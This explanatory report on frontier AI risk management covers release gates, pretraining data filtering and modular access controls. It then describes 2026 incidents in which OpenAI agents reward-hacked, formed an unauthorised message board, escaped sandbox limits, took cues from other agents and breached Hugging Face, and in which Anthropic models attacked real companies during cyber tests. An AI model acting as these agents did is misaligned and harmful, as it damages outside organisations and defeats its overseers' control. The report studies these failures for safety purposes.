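A gate that stops 90% of the harm from outside users cuts the total chance of harm by about 3.5 percentage points, more than the company could gain by closing any other single route. Making that gate perfect removes only another 0.4 points. Keeping the gate at 90% and halving the chance of harm through each of the other four routes would lower the total from 4.3% to 2.4%. Once a release gate works fairly well, further effort is likely to do more good elsewhere.

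In practice, the only perfect release gate is to keep the model inside the company. Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were considering this by November 2026, according to Mills, who draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate over whether to reserve the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In the example, a model kept internal still carries a 3.9% yearly risk.

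The last column of the table shows what happens if blocking access leads some people to steal the model instead. It assumes that half of the 3.6 points of risk the gate blocks returns as theft, which raises the chance of theft from 1% to 2.8% and brings the total to 6.1%. That is probably too pessimistic for most misuse. Stealing weights from a large AI company takes far more skill than opening an account, and Anthropic thought of Mythos as a target for "well-resourced attackers". A petty fraudster whom the gate turns away is more likely to try another company's model, which this calculation leaves out because it covers only one company. But a government that cannot buy access might well turn to theft.

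The example also keeps the risk from altered and copied versions at 1.5% however strict the gate is. A company that never released its model would give outsiders no answers to train on and no fine-tuning service, so that risk should fall too. If it fell to zero, the perfect gate would leave a risk of 2.5% instead of 3.9%.

Whether the routes are independent has a limited effect on the total. With no gate, the total must lie between 4%, if the other harms happen only in years when outside users also cause harm, and 8%, if no two routes ever cause harm in the same year. Links between routes matter more when a measure on one route changes the chances on another, as in the last column. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list such interdependencies among the field's unsolved problems, and warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and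 give a false sense of precision.

The example also simplifies by counting every serious harm equally. One theft by a hostile state could do more damage than many incidents caused by customers, and in that case the sum would understate the harm that a check at release cannot stop.

### The cost of earlier gates

David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues for earlier checks in *Why we should regulate AI before development*. Janků calls testing before release "necessary but not sufficient", partly because a company may discover that a model is dangerous only after building it. The model could then leak or be stolen even if the company never releases it. Janků wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

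Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a check before training has to rely on forecasts, and the evidence on those forecasts is discouraging. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published some of the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores meaning better predictions, and OpenAI tracks its logarithm. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this scale and GPT-4 about 0.91, and strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki wrote that it was not obvious beforehand that they would appear at those scores. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

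Under Pachocki's proposal, a kind of early check, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. The proposal is attractive because a developer can measure perplexity during pre-training, before the model becomes a product. But perplexity does not show which abilities a model has. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki admits two other weaknesses: companies measure perplexity on different texts, and it misses gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step. Pachocki had not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

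Some early gates don't require forecasting particular abilities. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei could extend it if progress on safety and security falls short, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay is close to METR's advice to secure the weights before building something more powerful, and it requires the company to expect only that the next model will be worth stealing.

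Such a gate sets a company back against its competitors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic had already made a similar sacrifice in April 2026, when it froze all changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning for about a month while it repaired them.

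Early checks are also less selective than checks at release. A company that cancels a training run loses the model's uses in medicine, teaching and ordinary programming along with the dangerous capability. At release the company can separate them, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Filtering the training data is more selective than cancelling the run because it can leave out one subject, but filters are imperfect and can remove harmless material. The check that METR and Stix and colleagues wanted before internal use avoids some of these problems, because by then there is a model to test. But it comes too late to prevent theft during training, and the company may still add abilities afterwards.

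### When the argument is decisive and when it is weak

A check at release is more effective when many people need the model before serious harm becomes likely. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of ransomware gangs that attack small and medium-sized firms, using AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. The damage grows with the number of gangs that have a capable model. One disloyal employee adds one more user, while a careless release could add thousands, so a release gate can prevent most of this harm. If the chance of harm from outside users were 20% instead of the original 4%, the total risk without a gate would be about 23%. A gate that stops 90% of the harm from outside users would cut the total to about 6%, a reduction of about three quarters. With the original numbers, the same gate removes less than half of the risk.

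METR calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure" and says it can prevent many harms by outsiders, such as cybercrime through the API and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. It wanted companies to keep the tests they already ran and add earlier measures. In an August 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said that all sufficiently capable models should have to pass safety tests before release, and called the idea "close to a consensus".

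A check at release cannot stop harms that require only one copy of a model or one person with access to it. Before release, a state could steal a model able to attack well-protected networks, or an employee could use a model to help make a biological weapon. This gap matters more the longer a model stays in internal use, and Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Some models may never face a release check because their developers never intend to release them. The gap matters even more when staff give such a model access to the company's code and computers.

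The concern that controls at release leave earlier stages unchecked is weak where the model adds little to what is already public. A thief gains almost nothing from weights that can do no more than a free model, and a disloyal employee could use the free model instead. The concern is also weak when the company guards its weights well, lets few people use the unrestricted version and keeps the period of internal use short, because outside users then account for most of the remaining risk.

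The release decision matters more for a developer that plans to publish its model's weights than for a company that sells access. After publication, the developer can no longer control who uses or alters the model, and anyone can get it without stealing it.

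## Pre-training: how dangerous abilities are learned, and what filtering the data does

Pre-training is the first chance to keep a model from learning dangerous abilities. If the model never learns them, a disloyal employee or a thief who takes its weights gains little. Developers rarely intend to teach anything dangerous at this stage, but models still pick up dangerous facts and general skills that can also be used in attacks. Filtering the training data works much better on the facts than on the skills.

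### Facts and skills that nobody set out to teach

During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts its weights to make the correct token more likely. Encoding facts about viruses in the weights helps the model predict virology papers, so it learns those facts without any engineer choosing them. This may not take much text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a little of it.

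Skills arise less directly. A model that gets better at programming also learns how programs fail. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to find and exploit software flaws. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

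Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack in the morning.

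Carlini and colleagues describe the finished model and do not say how much of its skill came from pre-training and how much from later stages. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks probably contributed, as post-training has to other recent gains, so filtering the pre-training data could have prevented at most part of the skill.

The problem extends beyond software. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless knowledge, as when a model combines its understanding of language with reasoning to solve problems that no training example covered. A developer can therefore remove every document about an attack and still train a model that can work it out.

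This is also why developers have to test a model to learn how dangerous it is. Small trial models are a poor guide. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they studied ordinary medical knowledge, but even then their smaller models did too badly on exam questions to show whether filtering had worked. A developer usually has to wait until it has a large model, then test copies saved during training, and may discover a new ability after paying for most of the training run.

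In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A month later it announced Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's biggest worry in internal testing was the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine them into a complete attack.

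### How a developer filters the data

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that shows the usual steps. The researchers first decided to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then needed a classifier to score every document for harmfulness. They had no labelled examples to test one on, so they had Claude write them, using a version without safeguards for the harmful ones.

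The researchers compared several kinds of classifier, from a simple search for names of dangerous substances to a large language model that checked each document against written rules. They scored each classifier with F1, which combines the share of harmful documents it catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and has a maximum of 1. The large model scored 0.96 but cost too much to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, that scored 0.94.

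Next they chose a threshold and removed every document that scored above it. A lower threshold removes more harmful text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool to keep the filtered and unfiltered sets the same size, then trained a model from scratch on each set.

The filtered model scored 30.8% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered one. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the margin over guessing from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. This is a modest success, because filtering removed only a third of the margin and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with.

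The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a good filter in advance. Adding the large model as a second check on the small one's decisions should have made the filter more accurate, but the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ from the artificial documents they used to compare classifiers.

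### Deep Ignorance

Filtering is particularly attractive for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals with a little further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well keeping knowledge out of a model holds up against such training. The team, mainly from the open-model research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion included extra scientific and instructional text.

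The filter had two stages. The first used key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms was kept, which cleared about 92% of the training documents with almost no computing. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents screened the rest for removal. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

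O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered data and others on data from two versions of the filter. The strong version removed everything the word list caught, without using the classifier. This was about 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of those in the last phase. The weak version treated the main data the same way, but in the last phase it removed only the documents that the classifier also flagged, about 5%. Both versions erred towards removing too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous biology text, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

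The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon but isn't dangerous in itself. A model that knows no biology can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

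The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. On the multiple-choice version they did much worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, lowered multiple-choice scores further. Filtering caused no noticeable loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

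O'Brien and colleagues retrained each model for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had targeted. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with post-training safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged but quickly wore away the effect of circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard.

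Even so, the retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle is finding good text to train on, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. But a state weapons programme may already have such text, and nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

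Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous text that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put them to the models with and without the paper's abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. But no combination held up when someone both retrained the model and supplied the text.

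O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is persuasive in the case of a trained biologist, but less so for a novice who needs the paper explained, or for an agent that searches the web and works through many papers by itself.

The models in the study were also weak by design. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they did not train any of them to hold a conversation. The tests measured recall of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. The researchers also tried training models on false biology documents in the hope of confusing them further, but this often raised their scores on dangerous biology instead.

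Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text could make models easier to trick into bad behaviour, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters targeted different things. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of the training documents, and a model cannot reproduce them without having learned them. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can do either regardless of what the filter removed.

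### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text when only one paragraph is a problem, and it misses short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge, and tried to keep a model from learning it while leaving the model good at biology.

The researchers used a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into recognisable features, and labelled tokens as medical if they strongly activated medical features. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training set. In one version, the model still saw the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. The other version also replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

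Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 1/7,000 of the full amount when they replaced tokens and about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on medical licensing questions but lost only a little ability in biology.

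The figure of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned, and an attacker could restore that knowledge far more easily than one might infer from that figure. Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. The model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method meant to remove a subject after training.

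*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that removing dangerous knowledge can leave blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms, because a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise a request it should refuse. Rathi and Radford found the opposite when they filtered by token. After refusal training, the model trained with the filtered tokens replaced refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

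The token-filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. A developer that removed several dangerous subjects this way might struggle to set different rules for each. Labelling errors were a larger problem. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and the filter became much weaker when Rathi and Radford added more errors at random. Removing more tokens compensated for a poor classifier but made the models worse at everything else.

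### Confining a subject to removable parts

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can remove. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to steer the changes from chosen examples into a chosen set of weights. In one experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, training steered the changes from 20 virology-related words and word pieces into one small part of the network. Deleting that part made the model worse at predicting text on dangerous biology. Even after retraining on virology, the damage to its predictions remained much larger on that text than on general text.

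Shilov and colleagues developed the method further and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Training on text that a classifier confidently labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. When the model trained on text that was clearly about something else, the reserved weights were switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Text the classifier was unsure about could change all the weights. At the end of training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

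The method handles mislabelled text better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights, so much of what the model learns from text the classifier missed can still be removed. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a little Spanish slipped through, while their method weakened more slowly. In a test on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as with a strict data filter, compared with 13 million after RMU.

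Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each subject its own removable module. Every layer of their network has a large core, which is always on, and several small modules, which the developer can switch on or off. The layer adds together the outputs of whichever parts are on:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. General text always trains the core, while specialist text always trains its own module and sometimes the core too. If specialist text trains the core more often, the model gets better at the subject, but more of that knowledge ends up in the core, where the developer can't remove it. In the main experiment, specialist text trained the core half the time.

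That experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language. With different modules switched on, the model closely matched five separate models, each trained on a different filtered dataset, for a fifth of the training cost. The saving could be larger, because four modules that work in any combination give 16 versions of the model from one training run.

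Roland and colleagues also left half of the training data unlabelled. They scored each model on each subject by the fraction of normal training an unfiltered model would need to match it, so a score of 1 means nothing was lost. On the removed subjects, the modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered models 0.85. Even successful removal leaves a score well above zero, because general language ability lets a model predict much of any specialist text.

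| Work | Largest model trained | Subject removed | Further training used to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology close to weapons work | 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | As much as it took to match the unfiltered model |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens to match the unfiltered model |
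| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | About 0.5 million tokens |

The attempt to restore the removed subjects in Roland and colleagues' models used only about 1/600 as much text as *Deep Ignorance* did. Roland and colleagues say that this represents a limited adversary and that more text or computing should restore part of the ability. They have not tested whether the separation survives post-training, which matters a great deal for a commercial model because reinforcement learning could spread a skill from its module into the core or rebuild it.

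### Tying the modules to access tiers

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, had already proposed linking such modules to users' identities. The paper starts from a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect might ask it, and the wording alone does not show which, as with requests about software flaws.

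Under Wybitul's scheme, experts would sort a field's knowledge into risk levels, and the developer would set a check for each level. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that identity checks would cost less than $2 per user.

The modules would enforce these levels. When a user asked about viruses, the model would begin to answer and its virology module would switch on. A separate system would detect this, check whether the user's account had permission for virology, and either let the answer continue or stop it. An attacker who kept the module from switching on would avoid detection but lose the module's knowledge. Wybitul described this part of the scheme as entirely theoretical.

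Roland and colleagues have since shown in small models that the modules themselves can work. In their design, the developer decides which modules are on before any request arrives, so the system doesn't have to detect the subject of a question. A company could give every account the core model and switch on the virology module only for vetted biologists.

An access tier could then control how much specialist knowledge the model has. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue only loosens the safeguards around a model that everyone uses, so anyone who gets past those safeguards gets the ability. With the module off, the model lacks most of the specialist knowledge, so a clever prompt can draw out much less. Vetting would still have to keep criminals out, because any who passed it would get the module too.

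Simpler methods can get a similar result. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a fully capable copy that has been trained on the removed material. They expect this to be fairly cheap for the developer and still expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use sensitive text that someone supplies. They suggest this weakness could also serve as a control if a company connected the model to a database of sensitive material only when a trusted user is asking.

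None of these arrangements protects the complete model from a thief who copies the core and all its modules, or from an employee with access to them, so the company would have to store the sensitive modules separately and guard them more closely. The modules could help more with open-weight models. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive ones before publication, so that people who download the model never receive them.

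### Where filtering falls short

Filtering training data is poorly suited to limiting hacking ability. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from security research papers, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting security papers. The experiment did not test whether it also made the model worse at finding flaws in programs, and there is little reason to expect a large effect if that skill comes from general coding and reasoning ability, as it did in Mythos Preview. Removing the ordinary code would ruin the model's ability to program. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

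When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cybersecurity abilities more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the experiment reduced its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic still added safeguards against cyberattacks before release.

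Virology is a better target for filtering because it depends more on particular facts. But Rathi and Radford experimented only on small models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that a much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of search results. They still think filtering would help, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason at length to reach an answer, which gives monitoring systems more to detect.

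A developer also has to choose what to filter before it knows what the finished model can do. Filtering is quick (O'Brien and colleagues' run took about a day and a half on 80 chips), but correcting a mistake takes more work, especially if too little was removed. A developer that removes too much can teach the missing material later, as Rathi and Radford propose, but one that removes too little must either train the model again or rely on unlearning, which a little further training can reverse. This favours filtering broadly and then restoring knowledge for the people who need it.

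But restoring it only for vetted users burdens legitimate researchers. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests to a general-purpose model. That is a small burden for the company, but it falls almost entirely on people who study infectious disease. Some of them work in countries where the required biosafety certificate does not exist. Wybitul suggests that developers approve these researchers by hand until regional authorities can offer an equivalent, and warns that linking real names to sensitive questions risks surveillance and leaks.

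## Training runs, safety tests and internal use before release

After pre-training, a model can do little except produce text. During post-training, its developer connects it to computers so that it can learn to run programs, edit files and look things up, and from then on it can do damage directly. An unreleased model acts on real machines during reinforcement learning, safety tests and internal use. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests, and at OpenAI the problem had begun in training.

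### Learning by acting

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI runs many of a model's attempts in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that carry out the model's actions, and limits what each sandbox can reach. But a model sometimes earns a high score by cheating or by getting round a limit, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. The agent got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Rewarding this behaviour makes similar behaviour more likely later.

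To check how Mythos Preview behaved during training, Anthropic had an older model summarise several hundred thousand training records. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview tried to get round network limits in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case that Anthropic saw, Mythos Preview used the access only to finish its task. At that success rate, a run of ten million episodes would include about 1,000 successes.

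Internal use can give a model much wider access. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that an agent working for an employee can usually use that person's tools, including those for starting jobs on the company's cloud machines. Many people in technology companies also let agents work without approving each step, because constant permission requests slow the work down. An agent may then be able to do nearly everything a researcher at the company can. At Anthropic and OpenAI, though, two people must approve access to model weights.

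### Why tests run with safeguards reduced

A model that refuses to attack a test system gets a low score whether or not it has the skill. For this reason, Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to test models without safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic do so in cybersecurity. The two companies use the results to judge how strong the safeguards need to be at release.

The companies remove different amounts of protection. Anthropic's 2026 incidents occurred in tests where it left out the classifiers and monitoring it uses with customers but kept the refusal training. OpenAI ran its models without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that accompany its products.

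These tests therefore combine a very capable model, an instruction to attack something and few safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the model cannot get out of the test environment. OpenAI later measured how much protection it had given up in the test it was running at the time of its incident. Its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and supporting software.

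### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The first signs appeared in training runs in May 2026. On 8 May an agent that could not complete its task tried to reach the internet and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note where other agents could find it, asking for a missing file. More notes followed, until agents that were supposed to work alone had a shared message board. By 26 May some of them had internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

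An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand what the messages meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

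On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. After finding that agents had gained administrator control of the service, the security team took it offline and tightened the limits. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were on the internet again.

Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and an account on another service that OpenAI does not name.

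Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems led to the discovery that OpenAI's models were responsible. Agents had gained administrator access to part of its research cloud, where, Axios reports, they could read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the link on 21 July and says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

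Ten weeks passed between the first note and the discovery that OpenAI's models were behind the attack. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and it later paused a larger training run.

That model was an internal research prototype, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and used by only a small number of staff. OpenAI called it a "pre-release model" in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but the August report says the company never meant to release it. Even a strict release check would not have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the test, without the full safeguards of the version OpenAI sells.

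### How OpenAI explains the attack

OpenAI found four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. The test encouraged the persistence. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents.

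Much of the attack did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them had already found the right answers by cheating, but they had read about the test online and reasoned that the scoring would also check how they reached the answers. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get round this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning and left. One noted that attacking an outside company would be unauthorised and paused, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead. OpenAI treats this as a failure of training, because the agents did not reliably tell messages left by other agents apart from instructions given by people with authority.

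Hugging Face's account supports the view that the models were pursuing a test score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical review, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Knowing what the agents were pursuing helps developers decide what to fix, but the agents controlled the same servers regardless of their aim.

OpenAI also blames gaps in its own protections. It used monitors that read models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what had happened.

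METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the training runs in May, the alert in June or the break-in to OpenAI's cloud on 19 July. The account of what staff missed therefore comes from OpenAI itself, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

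### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs, and on 27 July it notified the organisations affected. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

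In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software online, where 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour, then used what it collected to get into a security company's live database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

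Anthropic first described these incidents as mainly operational failures. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models then treated real companies as part of the exercise.

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Nobody had noticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious.

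In September Anthropic withdrew part of its first explanation because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. To check, researchers showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had said so only about 1% of the time.

The researchers also restarted the run from saved points and changed what the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that it might be, but its actions changed little. It abandoned its original plan only after an explicit statement that the machine in front of it was on the public internet, and even then, in 22% of the reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before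 the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and they kept trying to finish the task even when others could get hurt. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Both explanations can be true, because the open connection made the harm possible and the models' behaviour made it worse.

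| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training runs, then safety tests | Safety tests |
| Length | Ten weeks from the first note to discovery | Seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each |
| Internet access | Models broke through the limits | Left open by mistake |
| Agents | Many, sharing information | One in each run |
| Discovery | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI then traced it to its own models | Anthropic's own review |

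In July, Anthropic pointed to two of these differences, the open internet connection and its own discovery of the incidents, when it had an interest in seeming more careful than its rival. The first holds up well, because its models did not have to break through any limits to get online. The second is weaker, because Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's disclosure and found the January incident months after it happened. Anthropic was also encouraged in July that the research model had stopped its attack, but when Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually continued, so the good outcome may have been luck.

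Anthropic has given METR a broader remit than METR had at OpenAI. METR has access to records from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios, and AISI reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5.

### Anthropic's 24-hour check before internal use

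In February 2026, five months before these disclosures, Anthropic for the first time held back a new model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before staff could use it as an agent. Until then, staff could use a new model as soon as it passed the tests run during training. Mythos Preview had improved so quickly in training that the company feared a badly behaved version could damage its internal systems.

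During those 24 hours, only a small testing group had access. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal activity) carried out about a dozen assessments in parallel:

- They ran automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, including some with a version altered to be less aware that it might be in a test.
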